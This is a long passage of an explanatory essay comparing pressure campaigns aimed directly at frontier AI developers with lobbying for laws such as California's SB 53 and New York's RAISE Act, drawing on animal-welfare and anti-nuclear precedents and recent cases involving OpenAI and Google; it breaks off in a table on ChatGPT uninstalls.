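# Targeting AI companies directly or lobbying governments to regulate them

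## What are the two routes, and what does each ask for?

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People who think these companies test too little, disclose too little or move too fast can use boycotts, protests or open letters to press a company to change its practices. Or they can press a government to pass a law that binds every such company. Campaigners on the environment and the arms trade faced the same choice long before AI safety groups did.

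The choice exists because private companies build the technology. The research group Epoch AI's dataset of notable AI models lists 95 released in 2025, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. Companies working alone made 87 of them, and universities working alone made one. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI as the developers with the most computing power, though Epoch has so far covered only American firms. The list would still be short if it included the leading Chinese laboratories.

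### Why anti-nuclear campaigners mostly had one target

Writers on AI policy often compare AI with nuclear weapons. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons, and found that critics of the comparison point to the role of non-state actors in AI research, among other differences. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) says that AI is spread across the whole private sector and that governments have no monopoly on the chips, talent or know-how. Campaigners against nuclear weapons, by contrast, had to target governments, as the Nuclear Freeze movement did in the 1980s. The forum post *Efficacy of AI Activism* credits that movement with helping to bring about the decade's nuclear treaties.

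The exception was the private contractors that built parts of the weapons. Infact, an American group that had earlier organised against Nestlé over infant formula, launched a boycott of General Electric in June 1986. It ended the boycott in April 1993, when GE completed its exit from the business by selling its aerospace division to Martin Marietta. In Multinational Monitor's *GE Can Be Beat* (2001), Infact's director, Kathryn Mulvey, put GE's documented losses in hospital equipment sales at $75 million or more. GE usually told boycotters that it was filling government orders and that a company was the wrong target for a dispute over nuclear policy.

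That reply had some merit. The Cold War ended during the boycott, and the division changed owners instead of closing. Don't Bank on the Bomb's *Compelling a Corporation to End Its Involvement in Nuclear Weapons Production* reports that GE described its exit as a "business decision". A frontier developer can hardly give the same reply about its commercial models. Google, for example, decided to train Gemini without a government order and chose its release date.

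### Pressing a company

A company campaign is organised outside pressure on a named company to change its conduct, with a stated demand and a consequence for refusing. *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron and Diermeier, 2007) models it as a demand, a promised reward if the company agrees and a threat of harm if it does not. A concession is anything the company grants in response.

David Baron, a political economist at Stanford, named the wider practice "private politics," meaning conflicts that the parties settle without relying on law or government (*Private Politics*, 2003). His plainest example, in *Going Head to Head* (2003), concerns HFCs, refrigerant gases that Greenpeace blamed for global warming and that Coca-Cola used in its dispensing machines. Greenpeace targeted Coke directly instead of lobbying the Australian government or the US Congress to outlaw HFCs in the machines,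 or asking environmental agencies for new regulations. Before the 2000 Sydney Olympics, which Coke sponsored, Greenpeace published a poster of the company's polar bears on a melting ice cap and urged people to paste it on the machines. Coke announced that it would stop using HFCs in refrigeration by the 2004 Games, a commitment that covered only its own equipment.

Such a campaign has to make it damaging for the company to refuse. Greenpeace targeted reputation. Infact persuaded hospitals to buy their scanners from companies other than GE. It also put pressure on staff by singling out GE's medical division, whose employees had to explain why a maker of life-saving equipment also made warheads. A campaign against AI companies could in principle also put pressure on their business partners, since Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their computing power from cloud companies such as Google, Amazon,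 Microsoft and Oracle, according to Epoch AI.

Lawsuits are harder to classify because Baron's definition of private politics excludes the courts along with lawmaking. But when campaigners sue a named company and attach a demand, it makes sense to count the suit as a company campaign, because it threatens the company with harm if it refuses, much as a boycott does.

This comparison excludes persuasion from inside a company. A researcher who joins a developer to argue for better testing, or an adviser who makes the same case informally, may achieve a great deal, but the company loses nothing by refusing. The comparison includes employees when outside organisers enlist them, or when they join a public campaign with a demand of its own.

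### Pressing a government

A legislative campaign is an organised effort to get a law passed, strengthened, defended or enforced. It runs through drafting, passage, signature, the writing of detailed rules, and enforcement. The content can change at every stage, so advocates who stop after the legislature votes miss the last three. New York's legislature, for example, passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators had agreed to amend it. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) recounts her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments brought it closer to California's law. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can now write further rules, including extra reporting duties.

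Four measures matter most for frontier developers:

- SB 1047 was a California bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of the largest models; Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.
- SB 53 is its narrower successor, in force since January 2026, which relies mainly on making developers publish what they do about catastrophic risk.
- The RAISE Act is New York's counterpart to SB 53 and takes effect on January 1, 2027.
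- The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on AI, and it uses a threshold of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training to identify models that pose "systemic risks", as Epoch AI explains.

Companies have made three main kinds of promises. The first is a safety framework, a company's published policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it will do when it finds them. At least 12 companies had one by late 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). The second is a model card, or system card, in which a developer reports one model's tests, risks and safeguards. The third is a pledge that many companies sign together. The best known is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the UK government announced with 16 signatories at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

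All three began as voluntary public commitments. Some of the documents that were voluntary in 2024 are now legally required of the largest developers, because SB 53 obliges them to publish a framework and to report on each new frontier model.

### One demand on both routes

Take a demand that sounds simple: publish your safety tests before you release the model.

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card. Critics told Fortune (2025) that this broke promises the company had made to the US government and at an international summit. The campaign group PauseAI calculates in its *Open Letter Background Information* that the first safety report came almost a month after the public could use the model. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by PauseAI, that accused Google DeepMind of violating the Seoul commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers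 accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). They wanted a specific timeline for publishing safety evaluations of future models. A spokesperson told TIME that the company was already "fulfilling our public commitments".

Only Google's management had to agree to that demand. It could have done so the same afternoon, by issuing a public statement or revising a policy, and the agreement would have covered only Google. Nobody outside the company would have gained the power to enforce it, though the lawmakers could have written another letter if Google broke the new promise. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* itself describes the Seoul commitments as voluntary.

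On the legislative route, the same demand needed a majority in both chambers of California's legislature and then the governor's signature. The resulting statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with," deploying a new frontier model. A large frontier developer, one whose combined revenue with its affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous year, must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Developers can meet these requirements by including all of this information in a model card.

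The statute somewhat dilutes the original demand, giving advocates less than they first asked for. It changes "before release" to "before or at the same time", and "your safety tests" to summaries. A developer may also redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, if it describes and justifies the redactions and keeps the full version for five years. The statute's definition of deployment also excludes sharing a model with outsiders mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it, which could lead to disputes over early test versions.

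But the legislature also added provisions that the British lawmakers did not ask for in their letter. A developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, and a large developer can face a penalty for departing from its own framework.

Only California's attorney general can sue for those penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. The penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller one must provide the basic report but doesn't face this fine. Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that New York's version allows up to $3 million for repeat violations and also gives private parties no right to sue. Campaigners who catch a company in breach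 therefore can't sue it themselves, but they can write to an official who can.

### Four yardsticks

Comparing the routes means comparing wins, and a win has several dimensions.

| Yardstick | What it asks | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | How soon does the win take hold? | Time from the first public demand to the day the company changes its conduct or the law takes effect |
| Durability | How long does the win last? | Months, or later model releases, over which the new conduct continues |
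| Reach | How many competitors does it cover? | Share of relevant developers that the concession or law binds |
| Vulnerability to reversal | How easily could someone undo it? | Number of separate decision-makers who must agree to undo it, and the notice they must give |

How long lobbying takes depends heavily on when you start counting. California enacted SB 53 less than nine months after its introduction, and the law took effect about three months later. Counting from the introduction of SB 1047 in early 2024, the process took almost two years. Baron quotes the columnist Thomas Friedman, who wrote in 2001 that lobbying governments "takes forever" and that corporations can easily counter-lobby. California acted faster than Friedman's first claim suggests, and targeting a company directly can also be slow, since Infact needed nearly seven years to get what it wanted from GE.

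Durability has to be measured by what companies do, because they can announce changes without making them. Hiatt and colleagues found that pressure through government (public politics) led firms to adopt new internal practices, while direct pressure on firms (private politics) led them to change how they presented themselves to outsiders. If that pattern holds for AI companies, counting public promises would make targeting companies directly look more effective than it is.

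A commitment that has lasted for years can still be easy to reverse. A company may have kept a promise for five years, but its chief executive may still be able to drop it tomorrow. A law can also impose a duty that is hard to undo while leaving the details fairly easy to change. Under SB 53, a large developer cannot abandon its safety framework, but it can rewrite it as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

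A fair comparison of the two routes' reach has to use the same list of developers for both. If the list is Epoch's five American companies, a concession from one of them has a reach of 20%. The figure is lower if the list includes developers from China, which produced 30 of the 95 notable models in Epoch's dataset. Laws also differ in which developers they cover, and the EU's compute threshold is a tenth of the one in California and New York.

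A route can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, largely because of how many people must agree. A company's management can grant a demand quickly, but it can also withdraw it without anyone else's approval. A legislature is slower, but it can bind companies that never agreed. Those companies then have a reason to fight the bill, so advocates may have to accept weaker requirements in order to cover them.

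The pattern is not a strict trade-off, though. The Seoul pledge covered 16 companies at once, but no regulator can fine them for breaking it. GE's exit from nuclear weapons was slow and complete, but another contractor took over the work. SB 53 binds every developer above its threshold, including any that opposed it, though a single act of Congress could displace it through federal preemption.

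## When does a company give in to a campaign, and does that logic hold for AI?

A company's managers can grant a demand in an afternoon, but they need a reason to. In August 2023, Tyler Johnston proposed that a company gives in when it expects withstanding the campaign to cost at least as much as meeting the demand. He had recently stopped working on corporate campaigns at The Humane League, an animal welfare group, to look into similar campaigns on AI.

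Johnston was commenting on *Corporate campaigns work* (Harris, 2023), a post by Jamie Harris, who had studied the histories of several social movements. Harris argued that AI safety groups should learn from animal advocates, whose pressure had changed policies across the food industry. Harris had also found that opponents of the death penalty disrupted the supply of lethal injection drugs, and that campaigners probably sped up the adoption of Fair Trade certification by Starbucks and other chains. AI safety at the time had research institutes and a few small protest groups, but Harris thought it lacked an organisation with permanent staff that would keep pressing particular companies, politely at first and then in public if they resisted.

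Write W for the expected cost of withstanding a campaign and C for the expected cost of conceding. Johnston's rule is then:

**Concede if W ≥ C**

W includes lost sales, bad press, unhappy staff, strained relations with business partners and a higher risk of regulation. Johnston admitted that any estimate of W would be very uncertain. He called the rule speculation based on his own experience, and an oversimplification, because people in companies sometimes just want to do the right thing. He still thought it explained most of the difference between targets that gave in and those that didn't.

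David Baron's models of private politics involve a similar comparison, but both sides plan ahead. In *Self-Regulation in Private and Public Politics* (Baron 2014), an activist makes a demand and threatens a campaign. The company can first change its practices voluntarily to avoid or weaken the campaign. It changes less when campaigns are expensive to run, presumably because the threat is weaker. It also changes less when conceding would still leave it with some harm. The activist moderates its demand to get more voluntary change, though this can end with the company choosing to face a campaign.

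Johnston's rule should also include the harm a company expects to suffer even after it concedes. If that harm is R, the company should concede only if W ≥ C + R. Johnston raised a version of this when he noted that a company may worry about looking like an easy target next time.

A later paper, *Self-Regulation and the Market for Activism* (Baron, 2016), models a population of companies ranging from soft ones that a campaign can easily hurt to hard ones that it can't. Companies have to decide how to behave before they know whether activists will target them. Many therefore change their practices without ever facing a campaign, and a count of campaign wins misses those changes. Other companies are so hard to hurt that they ignore activists.

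Under the model, success rates from other industries are also an uncertain guide to AI. Baron notes that several empirical studies have found that activists choose soft targets, so a high success rate may mostly reflect good choices of target. Untargeted companies may also change to avoid a campaign, but this added effect depends on there being more potential targets than activists. The food industry has thousands, while frontier AI has perhaps a dozen, so each AI developer can expect some attention, but there are few untargeted companies left to influence.

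### The cage-free record

Advocates most often cite the precedent of the campaign to get food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. Harris quotes Lewis Bollard of Open Philanthropy, a major funder of the work, who credited advocates with about 3,000 new corporate animal welfare policies in ten years. Bollard wrote that almost 1,000 companies had kept their cage-free pledges, or 88% of those that had promised to finish by the end of the previous year.

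Advocates compile most of the figures. The Open Wing Alliance (2023), a network of animal groups founded in 2016, publishes an annual count, and Sarfas (2025) gives its July 2025 result in *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%*. The most recent figures come from a tracker called Chicken Watch and appear in *Tactics In Practice*, a March 2026 review by Andrea Polanco for Faunalytics, which does research for animal advocates.

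| Date of count | Pledge | Deadline | Share met | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Cage-free eggs | 2022 | 89% | Open Wing Alliance |
| July 2025 | Cage-free eggs | 2024 or earlier | 92% | Sarfas |
| February 2026 | Cage-free eggs | 2025 or earlier | 64% | Faunalytics |
| February 2026 | Better Chicken Commitment | 2025 or earlier | 6% | Faunalytics |

The drop to 64% came from pledges due in 2025. The Open Wing Alliance's 92% covered 1,147 companies, according to Food Processing's *92% of Global Cage-Free Egg Commitments Fulfilled*, and Faunalytics counts more than 1,000 pledges due in 2025. Together with the February percentages, these counts suggest that companies had met only about a third of the 2025 pledges. A few more may have switched without the public announcement that the trackers require.

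Some very large buyers fell short. Humane World for Animals' *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare* reports that the supermarket chain missed its 2025 deadline. A campaigners' press release, LiveNews.co.nz's *Asia Left Behind* (2026), reports that Unilever will end its commitment to reach 100% worldwide and that Sodexo has extended its timeline to as late as 2035 in some countries. Among American food manufacturers, Hershey and Campbell's have finished the switch, while Land O'Lakes and Flowers Foods removed their policies, according to Ohlemeier (2026), in *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust*. The percentages count Kroger and a small restaurant chain equally, so they may not reflect the number of hens affected well.

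Johnston's rule can explain this pattern if a company applies it twice, once when it makes the pledge and again when the deadline nears. A pledge to change suppliers in ten years costs almost nothing at first, so even a modest campaign can win one. Most of the cost comes near the deadline, and by then the campaigners may have moved on. To get the company to follow through, they have to make W large again. The grocery group Ahold Delhaize, for example, delayed its 2025 goal and then accepted a new one for 2032 after advocates campaigned against it, Faunalytics reports. Leading US restaurants and convenience stores that fulfilled their pledges took 6.57 years on average.

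The Better Chicken Commitment, which covers chickens raised for meat, is a harder test. Its five requirements include more space, more humane slaughter and slower-growing breeds. In North America, companies had met 1% of the pledges due by 2025. In a November 2026 survey of 64 companies in the German-speaking market, 45 had made a similar pledge but only three had carried it out. Most now say they will do so by 2030, according to Gschweng (2026) in *Masthühner*.

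Cost is probably part of the reason. Producing chicken to this standard costs 6% to 22% more, close to the 8% to 19% minimum that US producers give for cage-free eggs. But eggs are a minor ingredient for many buyers, while chicken is often the main part of the meal. The campaign is also newer, and advocates have put less work into it. A cost that looks prohibitive to one company can be tolerable when its competitors pay it too. In the Netherlands, the whole chicken industry has met a stricter standard than the Better Chicken Commitment, which Faunalytics attributes to cooperation along the supply chain.

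The campaigns probably caused many of the pledges. The charity evaluator Founders Pledge found in 2018 that large companies often announced pledges right after campaigns against them, and that pledges largely stopped in periods without campaigns. Some companies announced their pledges jointly with the advocates. It is harder to say how much the campaigns changed conditions on farms. Cage-free housing rose from 6% of US hens in 2015 to 46%, but ten states also banned cages for hens or restricted the sale of eggs from caged hens. After accounting for legislation, a study of 44 countries over 13 years linked each new corporate pledge to a rise of 0.035 percentage points in cage-free housing. At that rate, a hundred pledges would be associated with a rise of 3.5 points, which is meaningful but would not transform the industry.

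### Where the inequality flips

Suppose a food company spends $20 million a year on eggs, and cage-free eggs cost 15% more. Conceding would cost it $3 million a year. The company thinks a year-long campaign has a 25% chance of losing it $20 million in business, so it expects resisting to cost $5 million. Under the rule, it concedes because that costs less.

Suppose an AI developer thinks it has a 20% chance of losing $200 million in business, an expected cost of $40 million. Campaigners first ask it to publish a report on safety tests it has already run, which would cost $5 million, mostly in staff time and in what its rivals learn from the report. Then they ask it to delay its next model, which it believes would permanently cost it $300 million in profit for each month of delay.

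| Target and demand | W: withstand | C: concede | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food company: buy cage-free eggs | $5 million | $3 million | Concedes |
| AI developer: publish a safety report | $40 million | $5 million | Concedes |
| AI developer: delay a model by one month | $40 million | $300 million | Refuses |
| AI developer: delay a model by three months | $40 million | $900 million | Refuses |

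If delay costs the developer $300 million a month and the campaign costs it $40 million, the developer would accept a delay of at most four days to end the campaign. To win a three-month delay, campaigners would have to make the campaign more than 22 times as costly to the company.

The two demands can also interfere with each other. Suppose the developer expects the campaigners to accept the report and keep pushing for the delay, so that publishing would remove only a tenth of the $40 million in harm. The leftover harm R is then $36 million, and C + R is $41 million, which is more than the $40 million from refusing. The developer therefore refuses to publish a $5 million report that it would otherwise have published. A campaign that wants the report has to convince the company that it will stop, or at least ease off, once it gets it, which is awkward for a group whose real goal is a pause.

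A demand for a report can also become a demand for a delay. If a developer had to publish its report before release, and the report was running a month behind the model, as Google's was with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the cost in this example would rise from $5 million to about $300 million. The developer could avoid nearly all of that by starting the report earlier, so the demand is much cheaper to meet if campaigners make it months before a launch than if they make it in launch week.

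### Is the cost of falling behind unbounded?

Johnston doubted that his rule would favour campaigners in AI. A food company can switch eggs within weeks or months and pay somewhat more for one ingredient, so its costs are low and, more importantly, limited. With a technology as transformative as AI, he wrote, the cost of falling even slightly behind might have no limit. He pointed to Google, which went into a "code red" over a rival's chatbot even though it held over 90% of the search market.

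This can't be literally true for shareholders, who can't lose more than the company is worth. But the rule depends on what managers expect. If they believe the first company to build a far more capable system will keep its lead permanently, they will see a few months' delay as a threat to the whole business, and no ordinary boycott will threaten them as much. Managers who think a rival could catch up anyway will consider a delay less harmful. They will worry even less if their rivals have to slow down too, but a campaign against one company can't ensure that.

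The worry also applies only to demands that slow a company down or divert much of its staff and computing power. Many useful demands do neither. A developer can publish its safety framework, name the outside groups that tested a model, or promise not to punish employees who raise concerns, all without giving up its lead. Johnston conceded in a footnote that he was assuming meaningful safeguards were costly. If they weren't, he hoped friendly cooperation with the companies would be enough.

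Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro late, even though it was cheap to produce by Google's standards. A company may neglect even an inexpensive request when ignoring it has almost no consequences, because its staff have other deadlines. Pressure can be useful in these cases.

Low-cost demands carry a different risk, that the company will make an empty promise. Johnston had seen food businesses happily say they would strive for animal welfare while resisting any promise to meet a named certification standard. He expected AI companies to behave the same way, and in 2023 there were few detailed standards to hold them to. Animal groups had faced a similar problem when they wanted healthier chicken breeds but didn't yet know which were best, so they got companies to promise to use whichever breeds a certifier later approved. Johnston wanted a trusted body to approve AI safety tests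 in the same way, so that developers could commit to running them and publishing the results before anyone had settled the details.

Harris replied that campaigners can harm a company in several ways, including by wasting its time and raising the risk of harsh regulation, and that the race itself makes some of these harms larger. If a few months matter so much to a developer, a threat to delay it by a few months is powerful. Johnston agreed within weeks, and wrote that he was much less certain of his original view.

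The reply works only for some tactics. Cancelled subscriptions cost a developer roughly the same whether or not it is in a race. A strike by researchers, a court order or a supplier that withholds computing power would do more harm the closer the race is, because each takes away time. These tactics are also the hardest for outsiders to bring about. In the example above, campaigners who could credibly threaten a 20% chance of a three-month stoppage would raise W by $180 million, enough to win a total delay of about three weeks, but not a month.

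Harris also suggested that a diversified company might be more vulnerable to a campaign than a specialist. Anger over Microsoft's Bing chatbot could hurt sales of its many other products, whereas OpenAI had less to lose outside ChatGPT. The idea came from Harris's research on the American anti-abortion movement, in which boycotting everything one company sold seemed more promising than boycotting one type of product across all companies. The idea is plausible for Google, which has advertisers, phone buyers and office customers to worry about. But those customers would have to care enough about AI safety to give up a product unrelated to it. A company with many products can also absorb a loss in one more easily.

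### Boycotts, and customers that are companies

Harris's suggestion depends on how much boycotts hurt companies, and on average they don't hurt much. Danye Wang, Svenja Dube and Hye Seung Lee tracked store visits and card spending at more than 500 firms from 2018 to 2020, after news reports of poor environmental or social conduct. According to the University of Iowa's *Study finds consumers usually ignore attempts to make retailers behave* (2026), store visits often fell by less than one a day and almost always recovered within six weeks. The study covered bad news in general, so an organised boycott with a clear demand might have more effect. But a boycott can also backfire. When shoppers boycotted the food brand Goya over its chief executive's politics, others bought it in support, and Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company’s Bottom Line?* cites this as evidence that such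 a "buycott" can protect a business.

Reputation is the more promising target. An article in Fortune (2017) similarly concluded from the research that boycotts rarely impose large, lasting economic costs, but can damage a company's reputation and push politicians to keep their distance. Graphika's *From Consumers to Culture Wars* examined 30 prominent boycott campaigns against US companies between June 2025 and March 2026. The effects were mainly reputational in 83% of them, and only 17% had a visible financial impact, such as share price swings or changes in subscriptions. Netflix's share price dipped after Elon Musk urged people to cancel, but rebounded within about a week. Four of the 30 campaigns targeted technology companies.

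Those percentages describe damage, not whether the boycotters won. Graphika chose campaigns for their visibility and didn't count how many companies met the boycotters' demands. Even a proper count of concessions would be hard to interpret. Many companies grant minor demands before a boycott can begin, as Egorov and Harstad point out in *Boycotts are more likely to be effective*, so the boycotts that do take place disproportionately target companies that have already decided to resist.

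Results vary widely. In 1995 Greenpeace organised a boycott of Shell over its plan to sink the Brent Spar, a disused oil storage tank, in the Atlantic. Sales at Shell's German petrol stations fell by 40% at one point, and Greenpeace won even though governments had backed Shell's plan. Groups boycotted Nestlé over infant formula for more than a decade with little success, until regulators in many countries stepped in.

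Egorov and Harstad attribute the difference to competition. Drivers can easily buy petrol elsewhere, so a boycott of Shell is easy to join, and a petrol company on thin margins may never win back the customers it loses. Nestlé, by contrast, had a dominant position. Their theoretical model, which also includes a regulator, predicts that boycotts are more common and more successful in competitive industries. The two examples fit this prediction, but Egorov and Harstad chose them. The marketing scholar Yakov Bart similarly says in Mello-Klein (2023), *Do boycotts against McDonald’s and Starbucks work?*, that companies with a lot of market power are harder to boycott successfully.

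Few companies build frontier AI, but their chatbots are close substitutes for many everyday tasks, and a subscriber can switch in minutes. By Egorov and Harstad's reasoning, that should help campaigners. But competition also makes delay riskier for a developer, because customers can leave for a rival just as quickly while it waits. Fierce competition therefore makes a developer more likely to publish a report under pressure and less likely to postpone a model.

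Individual subscribers matter less to a developer that sells mainly to other businesses. When a company is too hard to hurt directly, Baron suggests campaigning against its suppliers and distributors, which he reports was often effective. Animal campaigners call this secondary targeting, and experienced ones told Faunalytics that it was among their most dependable ways to get a resistant company to change. Infact used a similar tactic when it persuaded hospitals to stop buying General Electric's scanners.

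For AI, the equivalent of those hospitals would be universities, banks, health services and public agencies that buy access to models. Campaigners could ask them to require a published safety report in their next contract. Each customer would then face its own inequality, which would be much easier to satisfy because asking a supplier for a document takes little effort and other suppliers exist. Ten customers with contracts worth $20 million each would account for the $200 million loss in the example above. The threat is weaker where a customer has built software around one developer's model, since switching could take months.

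Cloud companies have more power over an AI developer than any customer does, because the developer can't train a model without computing power. But they are poor allies for a campaign. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, so they would lose money by cutting those developers off. Researchers at AI companies are more promising allies, because they are hard to replace, many already worry about safety, and their departure would cause the kind of delay a developer most wants to avoid.

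## What have campaigns against AI companies won, and how quickly?

In May 2024 OpenAI released most of its former employees from a ban on criticising it, six days after a journalist revealed the ban. Two of its best-known safety researchers, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left on Tuesday 14 May. That Friday, Kelsey Piper of Vox described what OpenAI asked departing staff to sign, in an article whose key passage is reproduced in Willison (2024). The agreement forbade departing staff to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to admit that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all the equity they had earned, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

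Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded in a post on the Saturday. He said that OpenAI had never used the clause and that he hadn't known about it, according to Getahun's *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes the post, in which Altman called it one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running the company. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that OpenAI wrote to former staff the following Thursday to say it would not cancel their vested equity. In a statement that Quartz carried, the company also promised to remove the clause from its standard paperwork and to release people who had already signed, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual".

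That exception makes the size of the win hard to measure. Someone still bound by a mutual clause might not be free to say so, and the forum post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* pointed out how few people had publicly confirmed their release. But the pressure clearly caused the change, because the policy had stayed in place until Piper published the documents. Current employees then complained about it, and OpenAI dropped it within the week.

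This pressure was less organised than a company campaign, with no boycott or list of demands. It worked because OpenAI risked losing the trust of staff it needed to keep, while conceding meant giving up only a power it said it had never used.

### Safety documents from Cognition and Google

Johnston, who had proposed the rule about the costs of conceding, later founded The Midas Project, a nonprofit that campaigns against AI companies. Its first campaign, in 2024, demanded a safety policy from Cognition, the start-up that makes the coding agent Devin. Supporters criticised the company online, and emailed and called people with some influence over it.

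Johnston chose Cognition partly because it was relatively small. He expected larger companies to take more effort to beat, and he wanted to build supporters and a reputation before taking on the largest developers. Animal groups had grown the same way, starting with local restaurants that served foie gras and working up to McDonald's. Some readers of his announcement argued that he had picked the wrong company, because Cognition built its product on other companies' models and a safety policy there would not affect the most dangerous work. Another reader doubted that public criticism would hurt a company that sells to businesses, and suggested appealing to employees, investors and regulators instead.

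It is unclear whether the campaign won anything. Cognition's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) sets rules for people who use Devin and allows the company to monitor them for compliance. The policy is weak evidence of a concession, because most software companies have a similar one whether or not they have faced a campaign, and because it restricts customers, while a safety policy restricts the developer.

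Google's late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro is a better case for measuring speed, because PauseAI published a dated timeline. Google opened the model to the public on 25 March 2025. On 3 April its head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that there was no model card because Google considered the release "experimental". On 9 April Fortune asked about outside testing, and Google did not say directly whether the UK's AI Security Institute had taken part. Google published the card on 16 April, 22 days after the release and 13 days after the TechCrunch interview. It updated the card on 28 April to mention "third party external testers", without naming them.

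The press may deserve less credit than those dates suggest. The card appeared on the day Google moved the model from "experimental" to "preview", when one was due by Google's own reasoning. PauseAI says the two versions were essentially the same model, so the label gave Google a reason to wait without changing what the public was using. Reporters probably sped up the card's release or made further delay awkward. The update of 28 April looks more like a direct response, since Google added exactly what reporters had asked about.

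PauseAI's British branch collected signatures for the parliamentarians' letter by asking its members to email their MPs. When the letter came out on 29 August, the card had been public for more than four months. In the letter, which PauseAI (2025) reproduces, the parliamentarians complained that the card was "minimal" and lacked any real detail about outside evaluations. Critics of the campaign objected that Meta and xAI published less than Google did. Targeting Google made tactical sense, though, because Google DeepMind was the only frontier developer with its headquarters in Britain, where these politicians had some standing.

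Google DeepMind replied the same day. It stood by its process but told Fortune (2025) that the UK institute and other third parties had tested its models and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". The letter thus led the company to confirm something it had refused to confirm to reporters in April. The company did not say when the tests took place, which mattered because the Seoul commitments concern testing before release. It also did not offer the timetable for future models that the parliamentarians had asked for.

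### Who controls OpenAI

The campaign over OpenAI's restructuring asked for much more than a document, and it needed help from public officials to win. OpenAI began as a charity, and its nonprofit board controlled the business that makes ChatGPT. In December 2024 the company announced a plan to turn that business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. The nonprofit would own shares in it but no longer control it.

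Charities in California, former employees and academics objected to OpenAI's restructuring. In April 2025, a group that included former OpenAI staff published an open letter, *Not For Private Gain*, to the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. Attorneys general supervise charities and can sue to stop them from giving away assets held for a public purpose. OpenAI was also short of time, because part of a large investment led by SoftBank depended on its finishing the restructuring by the end of the year.

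OpenAI retreated on 5 May, a little over four months after announcing the plan and about two weeks after the letter. It said it had decided to keep the nonprofit in control after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general. In October the attorneys general let an amended restructuring go ahead. The nonprofit kept the power to appoint the company's directors, and its safety committee kept the power to halt the release of a model. On safety questions, the directors may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

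The critics did not get everything they wanted. OpenAI removed the caps on investors' profits, which many critics had wanted to keep, and the nonprofit ended up with a stake of roughly a quarter. The dispute also burdened some of the groups involved, because OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofit critics, including The Midas Project, in its litigation with Elon Musk.

The attorneys general, not the campaigners, had the power to block the deal, so the campaigners can't claim most of the credit. But they brought legal arguments, former insiders and public attention to the case, which probably made it harder for the officials to approve the first plan quietly. They didn't need a new law, because they found an existing legal duty that applied to the company and persuaded the officials who enforce it to take an interest. Few other developers could be challenged this way, because few are charities.

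### What the ChatGPT boycott cost OpenAI

In early February 2026, a campaign called QuitGPT began urging people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions and delete the app, according to Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral*. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* lists complaints about political donations by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and about US Immigration and Customs Enforcement using an OpenAI model to screen résumés. These first complaints had little to do with catastrophic risk. Organisers reported more than 17,000 pledges.

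The boycott grew after Friday 27 February, when the Trump administration labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" for refusing a Pentagon contract that lacked explicit limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Hours later OpenAI signed its own Pentagon deal. By Monday evening in the United States, Altman was saying that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy" and that OpenAI was working with the Pentagon on additions to it, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Says Pentagon Deal Looked ‘Sloppy’* (2026) reports.

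OpenAI took three days to change course. The new contract language bars anyone from intentionally using its systems for domestic surveillance of Americans, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026). It restricts the use of data bought from commercial brokers, such as phone location records. Intelligence agencies like the National Security Agency would need a separate contract change to use OpenAI's services. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called this a significant improvement on surveillance, but added, "It does not address autonomous weapons concerns, nor does it claim to." Other legal experts questioned how anyone would enforce the terms. Some OpenAI staff wanted independent lawyers to review the full contract and report back to them.

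How much of this did the boycott achieve? The app data show a sharp reaction and a small loss. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, uses estimates from the analytics firm Sensor Tower:

| Measure for ChatGPT in the US | Change |
|---|---|
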